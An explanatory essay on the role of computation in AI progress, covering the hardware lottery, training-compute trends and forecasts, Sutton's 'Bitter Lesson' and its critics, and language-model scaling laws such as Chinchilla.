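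The unpopularity of neural networks also caused some of the delay. In an interview described in Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Oral History of AI*, LeCun recalled that people had mocked neural networks, and he stopped working on them from 1996 to 2002. Around 2012, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by him and his collaborators because it used neural networks. They were unpopular partly because weak hardware had produced unimpressive results, but they remained unpopular after suitable GPUs were available.

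Hooker's thesis therefore explains the timing well, since unsuitable hardware helped keep a good method out of use for decades. Once neural networks had enough data and computation, they beat their rivals by a wide margin, so the case doesn't show that hardware can make an inferior method win in the long run.

### Specialised chips and rival methods

Since 2017, chipmakers have increasingly designed hardware around neural networks. Nvidia's V100, released that year, introduced tensor cores, units that only multiply matrices, usually with low-precision numbers. According to *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores* (2025), almost half of the machines on the November 2025 TOP500 list of the fastest supercomputers have low-precision matrix hardware. Hooker had warned that such specialisation would make unconventional methods more expensive to try. Her example was capsule networks, an alternative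 design for image recognition that ran reasonably well on CPUs but very poorly on GPUs and Google's AI chips.

More recent evidence supports her view that methods poorly suited to the hardware are at a disadvantage. According to *EmuGEMM* (2026), recent Nvidia chips do 8-bit integer arithmetic up to 112 times as fast as the 64-bit arithmetic that many scientific programs use. A method that depends on 64-bit arithmetic can therefore be limited to less than 1 percent of the chip's top speed. To match a method that runs at full speed, one that can use only a tenth of that speed must reach the same result with a tenth of the operations.

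Chipmakers also remove obstacles for the dominant method first. The Transformer, the design behind most current language models, needs many exponentials as well as matrix multiplications. According to *Fast Polynomial Transcendentals for LLMs* (Hu, 2026), matrix units became much faster in Nvidia's Blackwell generation, while the units for exponentials lagged behind and began to slow Transformers down. Nvidia responded in the next version of the chip by raising the rate from 16 to 32 exponentials per clock cycle in each processing block, according to *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026). Nvidia reports that its Rubin chips calculate exponentials twice as fast as the original Blackwell chips at 32-bit precision and four times as fast at 16-bit. Nvidia has no comparable reason to redesign a chip for a little-used method with a different bottleneck.

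Some rivals have adapted to the hardware instead. Mamba processes text in order and keeps a running summary of what it has read, whereas a Transformer compares the words with one another. *Transformers are SSMs* (2024), which introduced a second version of Mamba, identifies the hardware and software techniques built around Transformers as a major obstacle to new designs. The second version does much of its calculation by multiplying blocks of matrices, and it also borrows design features from Transformers. According to *DeMa* (2026), these changes make training 2 to 8 times faster. The obstacle is smaller for methods that researchers can rewrite as matrix multiplication, though rewriting a rival this way also makes it more like a Transformer.

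Part of the difficulty is software, which is cheaper to change than a chip. *Pushing Tensor Accelerators Beyond MatMul in a User-Schedulable Language* (2025) argues that matrix units are little used outside AI and scientific computing partly because they are hard to program, and shows that many signal-processing tasks could use them. Scientists who need 64-bit precision can also get it by combining several 8-bit calculations. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) argues that researchers can influence hardware by writing algorithms for chips that are not yet widely available, which helps create a market for those chips. Hooker estimates that developing a new chip costs $30–80 million, so this plan is realistic mainly for ideas with likely commercial uses.

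It is much harder to show that specialised chips have kept a better method from succeeding. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) says only that this could happen to text diffusion, which produces a passage by repeatedly refining all of it. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) argues that the economics of GPUs favoured the Transformer, but grants that this doesn't make the alternatives better. Hooker acknowledged in 2020 that researchers can rarely find out how an abandoned idea would have done on hardware designed for it.

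## 2012–2018: Training budgets outgrow Moore's law

In 2012, two GPUs were enough to train AlexNet. Over the next five years, the computation used to train the largest AI systems grew much faster than chips improved, mainly because developers used far more chips. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that this training compute had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. Doubling every two years, as in Moore's law, would have increased it only 7-fold.

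### From AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero

Amodei and Hernandez selected 15 systems that were fairly well known, used a lot of computation for their time and came with enough published detail for an estimate. The series ran from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's laboratory DeepMind that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. They estimated training compute in two ways, which gave almost the same answer for AlexNet:

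- **Counting operations:** 1.2 million images × 90 passes × 0.75 billion multiply-add steps × 2 × 3 ≈ 4.9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Each step counts as two operations. The factor of 3 is there because backpropagation takes about twice as much computation as running the network forwards.
- **Counting chip time:** 2 GPUs × 1.58 × 10¹² FLOP/s × 5.5 days × 0.33 utilisation ≈ 5.0 × 10¹⁷ FLOP.

For other systems, the two methods agreed less closely. OpenAI aimed only for estimates within a factor of 2 or 3 of the true value, and an error of that size matters little in a 300,000-fold rise.

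In 2016, for one of the 15 systems, Google researchers ran 800 GPUs for 28 days on a program that searched for better network designs. They used 400 times as many chips as AlexNet and ran them about 5 times as long, but each chip was only 2.7 times as fast. Together, these factors imply about 5,400 times as much computation, with most of the increase coming from the number of chips. Amodei and Hernandez likewise attributed the overall trend mainly to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

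OpenAI later added systems from 1959 to 2012 to its analysis and found that training compute had doubled about every two years over that period. The booms and busts in AI funding during those decades had little visible effect on the trend.

### A larger sample and a slower trend

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, repeated the exercise with 123 systems from 1952 to 2022. Each system had to learn from data, advance the state of the art and be notable, for instance because more than 1,000 papers had cited it. The researchers used their own judgement for systems from 2020 onwards, which had little time to collect citations. They fitted straight lines to the logarithm of training compute over time.

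Before 2010, training compute doubled every 21 months (95 percent confidence interval 17 to 29 months). From 2010 to 2022, it doubled every 5.6 months (5.0 to 6.2). Both studies found a sharp break from Moore's law, but they disagreed about how fast compute grew afterward. Doubling every 5.6 months multiplies compute by about 4.4 in a year and about 1,700 in five years, while doubling every 3.4 months multiplies it by 11.5 in a year and about 200,000 in five.

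The earlier figure of 21 months may be compatible with Moravec's claim that the typical AI program had about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Sevilla and colleagues measured the total computation used to train landmark systems, which could run for longer, or on better machines, than a typical program. They also had only 19 such systems for nearly six decades.

To find out why their result differed from OpenAI's, Sevilla and colleagues fitted separate trends to the period OpenAI had studied and to the years after it.

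| Period | Systems | Doubling time in months | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2012 to December 2017 | 31 | 3.7 | 2.8–6.2 |
| December 2017 to February 2022 | 62 | 4.5 | 3.3–7.1 |
| September 2012 to February 2022 | 93 | 5.7 | 4.9–6.8 |

Over the period OpenAI studied, a sample with twice as many systems gave nearly the same result, so the main problem was the choice of period, not the small sample. Growth over the whole decade was slower than in either part because the two fitted lines don't meet. The first ends at about 10²¹ FLOP and the second starts at about 5 × 10¹⁹, partly because a few exceptionally large systems, including AlphaGo Zero, came near the end of the first period.

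Sevilla and colleagues preferred to treat these large systems as a separate trend, which began in late 2015 when companies started to spend much more on flagship projects. With those systems excluded, training compute doubled every 4.5 months before the end of 2017 and every 4.2 months after it. However, the researchers picked out the large systems by eye, then chose a statistical threshold to match, and said they were not confident in the distinction.

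The trend in the largest systems looks very steep if it ends with AlphaGo Zero and almost flat if it starts there. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model and the largest system of that year, took only about 1.5 times as much computation as AlphaGo Zero on the estimates available to Sevilla and colleagues. Epoch AI now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, less than 1/200 of the amount implied by OpenAI's 300,000-fold rise. In Epoch's current data, the largest system before 2018 is a Google translation program from 2016, at about 14,000 times AlexNet's training compute. The 300,000-fold figure therefore depends heavily on one unusual system, but a 14,000-fold rise in four years is still far faster than Moore's law.

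### The measured series to 2026

In 2024, Epoch AI updated the analysis with three times as many estimates. Training compute for notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010, with a 90 percent interval of 3.7 to 4.6. Growth among the ten largest models at any time had slowed to a factor of about 4.2 a year after 2018. One explanation, which Epoch AI offered without much confidence, is that AI experiments had been using far less computing power than was available, a situation called a hardware overhang. Researchers in the early 2010s could therefore scale up quickly by using more existing chips, but training runs beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better hardware.

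This explanation fits OpenAI's account of the period, in which most results from 2012 to 2014 used one to eight GPUs and large projects from 2014 to 2016 used 10 to 100. A laboratory can go from two chips to 100 without a new data centre.

Epoch AI's more recent fit, to 428 notable models released up to September 2025, shows training compute growing by a factor of 4.7 a year (interval 4.3 to 5.2). For the leading language models since 2020, Epoch AI estimates fivefold growth a year (interval 4 to 6). The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is a billion times AlexNet's training compute in less than 13 years, or average growth of about fivefold a year. If training compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months after AlexNet, the largest run of July 2025 would have used about 35,000 times as much computation as Grok 4.

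Estimates for individual models are much less certain than these growth rates. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the methods behind its database, describes three levels of confidence, at which estimates may be too high or too low by a factor of up to 3, 10 or 31. GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, is in the least certain group because OpenAI did not publish its training details. Such errors have less effect on growth rates measured over a long period. Even if the figure for Grok 4 were 31 times too high, growth since AlexNet would still have averaged almost fourfold a year.

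The most recent part of the series is the least reliable. At fivefold growth, a record run in July 2026 would have used about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, but Epoch AI knew of no run larger than Grok 4's. Growth may have slowed, or developers may not have disclosed their larger runs. Outside estimates can also be too high. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that outsiders generally overestimate the computation used to train its Claude models, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

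### Forecasts of when the money would run out

The computing used in the largest training runs was growing more than tenfold a year. Amodei and Hernandez thought that cost would eventually limit the number of chips in a training run. But the hardware for the largest runs of 2018 had cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on computing hardware. They therefore thought it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop soon.

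Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, tried to calculate when it would. He assumed that training compute doubled every 3.5 months, the figure OpenAI had first published, and that computation became ten times cheaper every 4 to 12 years. On these assumptions, he calculated that the cost of the largest experiment would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. The time left is then

years left = years per tenfold rise in cost × log₁₀(spending limit ÷ present cost).

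Carey put the present cost at $10 million, his rough estimate for AlphaGo Zero. For a private company he set the limit at $20 billion, about what Amazon or Google each spent on all research and development in a year. The logarithm of 2,000 is 3.3, so companies could keep up for about 3.7 to 4.6 years. For the American government he used $200 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, which is about the share that the Manhattan Project took at its peak. That would last 5 to 6 years, and hardware a thousand times cheaper than expected would add another 3 to 4. (A slip in the arithmetic made his tenfold times slightly too long. Correcting it brings the dates for companies and government forward by three to six months.)

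In *AI and Compute*, a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, Lohn and Musser (2022) extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling trend and estimated the cost of the computing at the rates Google charged to rent its AI chips. On that trend, a training run would need about 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2021 and cost over $450 million. The cost of a run would reach $13 billion, as much as the search for the Higgs boson, by May 2023 and exceed American GDP by June 2026.

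Even if a dollar bought twice as much computation every two years, the cost would reach GDP only 11 months later, in May 2027. Lohn and Musser also estimated that data centres received 35 million AI chips each year and that each chip lasted three years. On those estimates, a single training run that followed the trend would need all of these chips for three years by December 2025. A supply ten times larger would delay that date by only a year.

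| Forecast | Limit | Date at which the trend reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Carey, company | $20 billion | 2022 to early 2023 |
| Carey, government | $200 billion | 2023 to 2024 |
| Carey, government with far cheaper hardware | $200 billion | Up to about 2028 |
| Lohn and Musser, cost | American GDP | June 2026 to May 2027 |
| Lohn and Musser, chips | All data-centre AI chips for three years | December 2025 |

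These dates were upper bounds in both forecasts. Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two to three years at the latest and suspected it already had, because GPT-3 used less than a fifth of the computation the trend predicted.

### Which assumption failed

The trend had ended by 2020, before the earliest date in the table and before anyone had reached these limits. To stay on Carey's trend, the largest run at the time of GPT-3 would have needed nearly 500 times the training compute of AlphaGo Zero. Sevilla and colleagues cite an estimate of about $4.6 million for training GPT-3, less than half of what Carey thought AlphaGo Zero had cost. In 2018, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for another five years, a prediction Carey called bold.

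The growth rate was therefore the assumption that failed. Lohn and Musser also started their projection from a point on the trend line rather than from a real model. According to Epoch AI's data, the largest system by the end of 2021 had used about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly a fortieth of the trend's value. No model passed the trend's end-of-2021 value until xAI's Grok 3 in February 2025. The trend's value for June 2026, when the projected cost equalled GDP, was about 10,000 times the computation used for Grok 4.

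Lohn and Musser's assumptions about chip prices were somewhat pessimistic, but this made little difference. They compared chips on 32-bit arithmetic and found almost no improvement in price since 2017, although they noted that AI training had moved to faster, less precise formats. Since 2023, performance per dollar has doubled every 1.7 years, faster than in their most favourable case. But if compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months, even that rate would have postponed the limit by only about a year.

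Both forecasts also underestimated how much investors would spend on AI as a whole. Lohn and Musser thought it improbable that anyone would soon spend $13 billion to train one model. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026. Epoch AI put the industry's yearly capital spending at close to $1 trillion. These sums also cover research and running finished models, so they don't show that any single training run has reached Carey's limits.

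Lohn and Musser expected slower growth in compute to shift researchers' focus partly from scale to better algorithms and specialised applications. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later also described slower growth at the start of the 2020s. But the largest known training run grew about 250-fold between the end of 2021 and July 2025.

 Even so, the largest known training run grew about 250-fold between the end of 2021 and July 2025.

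At the growth rates measured since, the limits in these forecasts are further off but not remote. If the cost of the largest training run grows 3.5-fold a year from GPT-3's $4.6 million, it reaches Carey's $20 billion in early 2027, his $200 billion at the end of 2028 and American GDP around the end of 2032. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* assumed slower growth, about 1.6-fold a year from $380 million in 2025, and projected a $233 billion run in 2040, with a 90 percent interval of 2033 to 2062. With 3.5-fold annual growth from the same starting point, the cost would reach $233 billion in about 2030.

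## 2019: Sutton's argument that methods which use more computation win

Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued from the history of AI that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. His essay became influential in the companies that build language models. According to Karpathy (2025), in *Animals vs Ghosts*, researchers at these companies routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it automatically benefits from added computation.

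### The premises

Sutton's argument has four main premises:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper. Sutton calls this a generalisation of Moore's law, so he needs falling prices, not a particular number of transistors.
2. Researchers mostly plan as if the available computation were constant. If it were, building in human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program.
3. Built-in knowledge helps at first, but the gains level off and the knowledge can even hold back further progress. Sutton's reason is that the world is endlessly complex, so people can never write down enough of it.
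4. Search, as in chess programs, and learning from examples or experience keep improving as computation grows.

If all four are true, methods that improve with more computation eventually overtake methods that rely on built-in knowledge. Even then, researchers could use human knowledge now and switch later. Sutton grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but says that in practice they do. He argues that time spent on one is not spent on the other, that researchers become attached to their own approach, and that built-in knowledge complicates a program in ways that make extra computation harder to use.

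Sutton accepts that AI needs sophisticated algorithms. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he said that researchers should look for algorithms that improve with computation rather than with human input. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025) distinguishes Sutton's essay from the popular slogan "Scale Is All You Need" and argues that scaling alone is not enough.

### How long the better method takes to win

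Sutton writes that massively more computation becomes available over "a slightly longer time than a typical research project". Whether a general method can win in that time depends on how far behind it starts and how fast computation grows.

Suppose that two teams write programs for a board game. The first program contains a lot of expert knowledge. It starts with an Elo rating of 1,800 and gains 50 points from each tenfold increase in computation. The second relies on search and learning, starts at 1,400 and gains 250 points per tenfold increase. The gap of 400 points shrinks by 200 with each tenfold increase, so the second program catches up after a hundredfold increase, or about 6.6 doublings. In general,

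years until the curves cross = (initial gap ÷ difference in gain per tenfold increase) × doubling time in years ÷ 0.30.

| Doubling time of computation | Years until the general program catches up | Its position after a three-year project |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 13.3 | 310 points behind |
| 1 year | 6.6 | 220 points behind |
| 6 months | 3.3 | 40 points behind |
| 3.4 months | 1.9 | 240 points ahead |

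If computation doubles every year, a team with three years of funding is right to choose expert knowledge, though it would be wrong to assume that its lead will last. A team planning for ten years should choose the general method, which will be 200 points ahead by then.

The example also shows how much Sutton's conclusion depends on the third premise. Suppose the first team keeps adding knowledge by hand and gains another 40 points every year. If computation doubles yearly, hardware alone would close the gap by about 60 points a year, but the first team's gains reduce that to 20, so the general program takes 20 years to catch up. If computation doubles every two years, hardware would close the gap by only 30 points a year, and the general program falls further behind. Sutton's conclusion therefore requires hand-built progress to slow down or hardware to improve fast enough to outpace it.

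Michael Nielsen, who calls himself an interested outsider to the field, objected that Sutton's "ultimately" could mean 5, 20 or 100 years. His example was AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, starting only from the rules. He guessed that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997. Deep Blue combined massive search with about 8,000 features for judging positions, many drawn from expert knowledge. A researcher in 1997 would have done best with such a hybrid, even if Sutton is right about the long run.

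### Go, speech and vision

Besides chess, Sutton's main example is Go. After one move by each player, there are 400 possible positions in chess but about 130,000 in Go. Early programmers therefore tried to avoid search by using human knowledge of Go. Sutton argues that their efforts proved irrelevant or worse once others applied search effectively at a large scale.

Thompson and colleagues describe several steps in between. In 2006, programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many possible continuations and concentrating on the promising ones. With it, a program reached the level of an advanced amateur on a small board. In 2008, the developers of MoGo ran this kind of search on supercomputers. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined search with neural networks, beat the European champion 5–0 in 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, 4–1 in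 2016. By a rough estimate, AlphaGo used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue, or about 13 doublings in 19 years.

AlphaGo had first learned from human games. Its successors AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned without them and played better, which is the clearest support for Sutton's third premise. But progress in Go also depended on new ideas, which faster computers alone would not have supplied. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), Sutton described AlphaGo as a scaled-up version of TD-Gammon, an earlier backgammon program that learned by reinforcement, with an additional innovation in search.

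Sutton's example from speech recognition is a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a series of unseen states that produce sounds with certain probabilities. These statistical methods used much more computation, and they won. Over the following decades, statistics came to dominate language processing as a whole, and deep neural networks later continued the trend, using even less human knowledge and more computation. Sutton gives no error rates or amounts of computation, so this case is harder to check than chess or Go.

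Sutton also describes how computer vision researchers once designed programs to find edges, simple solid shapes or hand-chosen features of small image patches. Neural networks replaced these methods, as AlexNet's victory in 2012 illustrates. Sutton acknowledges that the networks still had some built-in structure, including convolution.

### A measurement across five domains

Thompson, Ge and Manso tested part of this argument with numbers. They collected records of performance and computing power in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape) and oil exploration. In each domain they fitted

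performance = a + b × log₁₀(computing power),

where b is the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power. They then calculated how much of the variation in performance this line explains.

| Domain | Data points | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained | Yearly growth in computing power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo points | 88% | 38% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo points | 49% | 95% |
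| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | 18–22 per forecast length | Error falls by 0.30–0.36 °F | 73–94% | 51% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points on a 100-point scale | 87% | 145% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% | 70% |

Under this formula, steady progress required exponential growth in computing power. If computing power grows by a factor of g every year, performance improves by a constant b × log₁₀ g a year. For Go this comes to about 71 Elo points a year, a little below the average of 84 that Thompson and colleagues measured for the period since the 1970s. If computing power had instead grown by the same absolute amount each year, a Go program would have gained 246 points between year 1 and year 10, then taken until year 100 to gain another 246.

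Without cheaper hardware, each further 246 points would cost ten times as much as the previous 246. Even as hardware got cheaper, spending sometimes rose sharply. The cost of the computers used for Go peaked with MoGo's supercomputers in 2008 and again with AlphaGo in 2016. In chess, the cost peaked with Deep Blue and then fell.

Thompson and colleagues conclude that computing power accounts for half or more of the improvement in these domains, but that share includes the changes in algorithms needed to use it. They argue that the correlations are causal, partly by citing experiments by practitioners. American government forecasters, for example, let a forecast run past its normal deadline to test whether a faster computer would help. Such tests show that more computation improves results, but not that it accounts for the whole share in the table. The protein figures are also very uncertain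 because only five of about 200 papers gave enough information to estimate computing power.

The study supports Sutton's first and fourth premises better than his third. It does not compare general methods with knowledge-based ones, and two of its domains rely heavily on human knowledge. Weather programs solve equations from physics, and oil companies use equations for how waves travel through rock. More computation lets forecasters divide the atmosphere into smaller blocks, and halving each block's length, width and height takes eight times the work. In these fields, human knowledge and computation have improved results together for decades.

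### Brooks and the human work that remains

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that the celebrated image-recognition networks contained an important piece of human design, convolution, which builds in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. A network could perhaps learn this from examples, but Brooks thought it would then need many orders of magnitude more computation. This is a problem for the strict version of Sutton's rule, because Sutton tells researchers not to build in symmetries, and convolution builds one in.

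Brooks also argued that machine learning had shifted human work to other tasks. One network read a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a 45 mph speed limit sign, a mistake no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red. Engineers could fix this by building in the ability to recognise colours under different lighting, or by collecting and labelling many more pictures. Brooks thought the second fix relied on human knowledge just as much as the first. People also had to design a suitable network and training procedure for most problems.

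Later developments have supported this objection. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Patel, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build practice environments to teach language models particular skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. Econlib, an economics website, argued in 2026 that people had shifted from using their insight to encode intelligence directly to using it to steer systems that learn. Sutton could reply that teaching a general system a skill is different from writing the skill into its program, but progress still depends on the supply of human work if every new skill needs its own human-made environment.

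Brooks was right that training would become too expensive for individuals and most universities. He called this unsustainable, and noted that a self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for computation while a human brain needs about 20. So far, companies have been willing to pay. His point about total cost still matters for anyone with a fixed budget, who has to compare the price of extra computation with the price of human design.

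Brooks's strongest claim about hardware has not held up. He reported that some computer architects saw the doubling time for computation on a single chip lengthening from one year to twenty. In the worked example, a twenty-year doubling time would delay the crossing to more than 130 years. But the performance of Nvidia's AI chips has risen about 200-fold since 2016. Nielsen expected Moore's law to fade gradually and guessed that computation per dollar might still improve a millionfold over a few decades. That would take 20 doublings, or 34 years at the recent rate of one every 1.7 years. Part of the recent improvement comes from specialised chips, which Brooks feared would tie AI to particular network designs, a version of the hardware lottery.

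### Were the successes chosen afterwards?

Sutton supports a claim about 70 years of research with four examples, all of them successes. Nielsen noted that nobody uses deep learning to build operating systems or pocket calculators, and that human ideas have contributed far more than Moore's law to factoring large whole numbers. He objected that dismissing these as not AI problems defines AI as whatever is difficult for traditional methods, which makes the rule true by definition. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that general methods keep winning but asks which problems this applies to. Nottingham, though sympathetic, concedes in *The Bitter Lesson Six Years On* that the lesson "only becomes legible in hindsight".

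Broader samples give Sutton's argument some support. The encyclopedia article *Bitter lesson* cites an analysis of 20 years of papers from a leading computer vision conference, which found strong adherence to his principles. It also cites a comparison of reinforcement-learning algorithms, in which general techniques for stabilising training clearly beat improvements specific to reinforcement learning. Thompson and colleagues covered more than AI, but they picked domains that already used large computers. They also left out three of the four oil companies they had meant to study, two for lack of data and one because its data looked unreliable.

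The lesson seems weakest where people can state their knowledge exactly. Nielsen quotes the physicist Kyle Cranmer, who says that standard deep learning is nearly hopeless for some calculations in particle physics unless researchers build in the relevant symmetries. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson applies more in fields where knowledge is weak or hard to express mathematically. Vision and speech fit that description, since people recognise faces and words without being able to say how. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) accepts Sutton's rule but distinguishes built-in knowledge from specialisation. As computation grows, developers need to know less about proteins to predict their shapes, but a system that predicts them still benefits from specialising in proteins.

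Cases from after Sutton published the essay are a fairer test of his argument, since he could not have selected them. Econlib counts GPT-3 and its successors as evidence for the argument, because general designs trained with enormous amounts of data and computation replaced systems based on linguistic rules. Sutton is less sure that they support it.

### Do language models follow the lesson?

Language models first learn by predicting text that people have written. In the 2025 interview, Sutton said they were clearly a way to use massive computation, but also to put in a lot of human knowledge. He expected them to run out of human data and lose to systems that learn from their own experience, by trying things and seeing what happens. That would be another example of his lesson. By 2026 he was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of it.

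In *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, Patel restated the complaint in terms of computation. Most of the computation spent on a language model goes into running it, when it learns nothing. Its training depends on human data, whose supply is hard to increase.

Patel nevertheless disagreed with Sutton's conclusion. He argued that imitation gives a model a useful starting point for learning by trial and error. Developers had used reinforcement learning to train language models that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and wrote complete working applications, and he thought this would not have worked from scratch. A model with no knowledge of mathematics would almost never produce a correct proof, so it would have no successes to learn from. Patel also pointed out that AlphaGo had started from human games and was still superhuman, although AlphaZero was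 better.

Sutton answered that researchers could always have started with human knowledge and added scalable methods later, but that in practice this had always turned out badly because they became locked into the first approach. The disagreement therefore depends on whether he is right about how researchers behave. The history of Go counts against a strong version of his claim, since DeepMind went from AlphaGo to AlphaZero within a few years. But Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so a program can generate unlimited experience by playing itself, which is not possible for most tasks outside games.

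Karpathy took a middle position, according to TBPN Digest's *Andrej Karpathy weighs in on whether LLMs are truly 'bitter lesson' compliant* (2025). He agreed that developers put human bias into language models when they select data and design rewards. But he doubted that animals show how to learn from nothing, because evolution shapes their brains before birth. Training on human text could be a rough substitute for that inheritance.

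Developers can also generate artificial training data, which might remove the limit set by the supply of human text. Sutton called this "a big mistake" in the Sequoia Capital interview, because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. His former student Khurram Javed added that people still have to decide which artificial data are good. The interviewer replied that developers can measure whether a dataset improves a model, and that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation. Javed answered that engineers have to keep correcting those simulations, and that a system should instead learn its own model of the world and correct it from experience.

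Vedder draws the opposite conclusion from the same lesson. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, he predicts that robotics will develop as language models did, with large-scale imitation first and reinforcement learning in simulation afterwards, and he sees this as the bitter lesson reaching robotics. The principle does not settle which method will scale best, because both sides can claim that their method makes better use of computation.

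Patel suggested that if AI systems become able to do research, the number of researchers will grow with computation, and they could build specialised knowledge into programs on a scale that people never could. The hand-built approach would then also improve with more computation. Sutton doubted that the scenario made sense, but he also described his lesson as an empirical observation about 70 years of history that need not hold for the next 70.

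Sutton founded Oak Lab in July 2026 to build AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts, according to *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* (Constantin, 2026). The lab plans to build a model with a trillion adjustable numbers. Javed, his co-founder, says this is impossible with current technology because just keeping that many numbers in memory would probably take more than 20 watts. The founders are counting on computation to become cheaper and more energy-efficient over the next five to ten years.

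## 2020–2026: Scaling laws and methods that pay off only at large scale

Within a year of Sutton's essay, researchers at OpenAI published formulas for calculating how much a language model would improve with more computing power. Sutton had not quantified the improvement for particular systems.

### What ten times the compute buys

A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss, which measures how badly it predicts, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the right token a probability of e⁻², or about 14 percent.

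Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained Transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters, another name for weights. They found that the loss fell as a power law in model size, in the amount of data and in training compute. For compute C, the law is

L = (C₀ ÷ C)^0.05,

where C₀ is a constant. Ten times the compute therefore multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Halving the loss takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times the compute. If training compute only doubled every two years, that would take 40 years. At the fivefold yearly growth of recent language models, it takes less than nine.

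These gains are small relative to their cost, but they were predictable. The law held across eight orders of magnitude of compute, so a developer could train a series of cheap models, fit a line to their losses and estimate the loss of a model that would cost thousands of times more. The shape of the network hardly mattered by comparison. With the number of parameters fixed, changing the ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 had only a slight effect on the loss.

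The law cannot hold forever, because some of any text is unpredictable, which puts a lower limit on the loss. Kaplan and colleagues expected the curve to flatten eventually but saw no sign of it in their data.

### The Chinchilla correction

A developer with a fixed budget still has to choose between a larger model and more data. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so

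C ≈ 6 × N × D,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Kaplan and colleagues advised spending most of any increase on size, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. A thousand times the compute would then go into a model about 155 times as large, trained on only 6.5 times as much text. In the next two years, developers built much larger models but kept the data at around 300 billion tokens.

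Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* and concluded instead that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With a thousand times the compute, each should be about 32 times larger. The best ratio in their experiments was roughly 20 tokens per parameter.

They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Developers usually lower it gradually over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same schedule for every run, regardless of the amount of data. A model measured partway through a long schedule does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point, so training on less data looked less effective than it was. Most of the team's models were also much smaller than those in the later study.

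Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's Gopher, about 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP. Their fitted formula shows why the smaller model should win:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 ÷ N^0.34 + 410.7 ÷ D^0.28.

The first term is the lowest loss possible on the text, the second is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited data.

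| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted total loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 60.0% | 67.6% |

The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla differ by less than 3 percent, but Chinchilla scored 7.6 points higher on the exam. A scaling law predicts loss, and small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do. Because of the floor, Kaplan's figure of 0.89 overstates the gain from more compute at this scale. Ten times Gopher's compute would, by the formula above, remove about 30 percent of the loss above the floor but only about 4 percent of the total.

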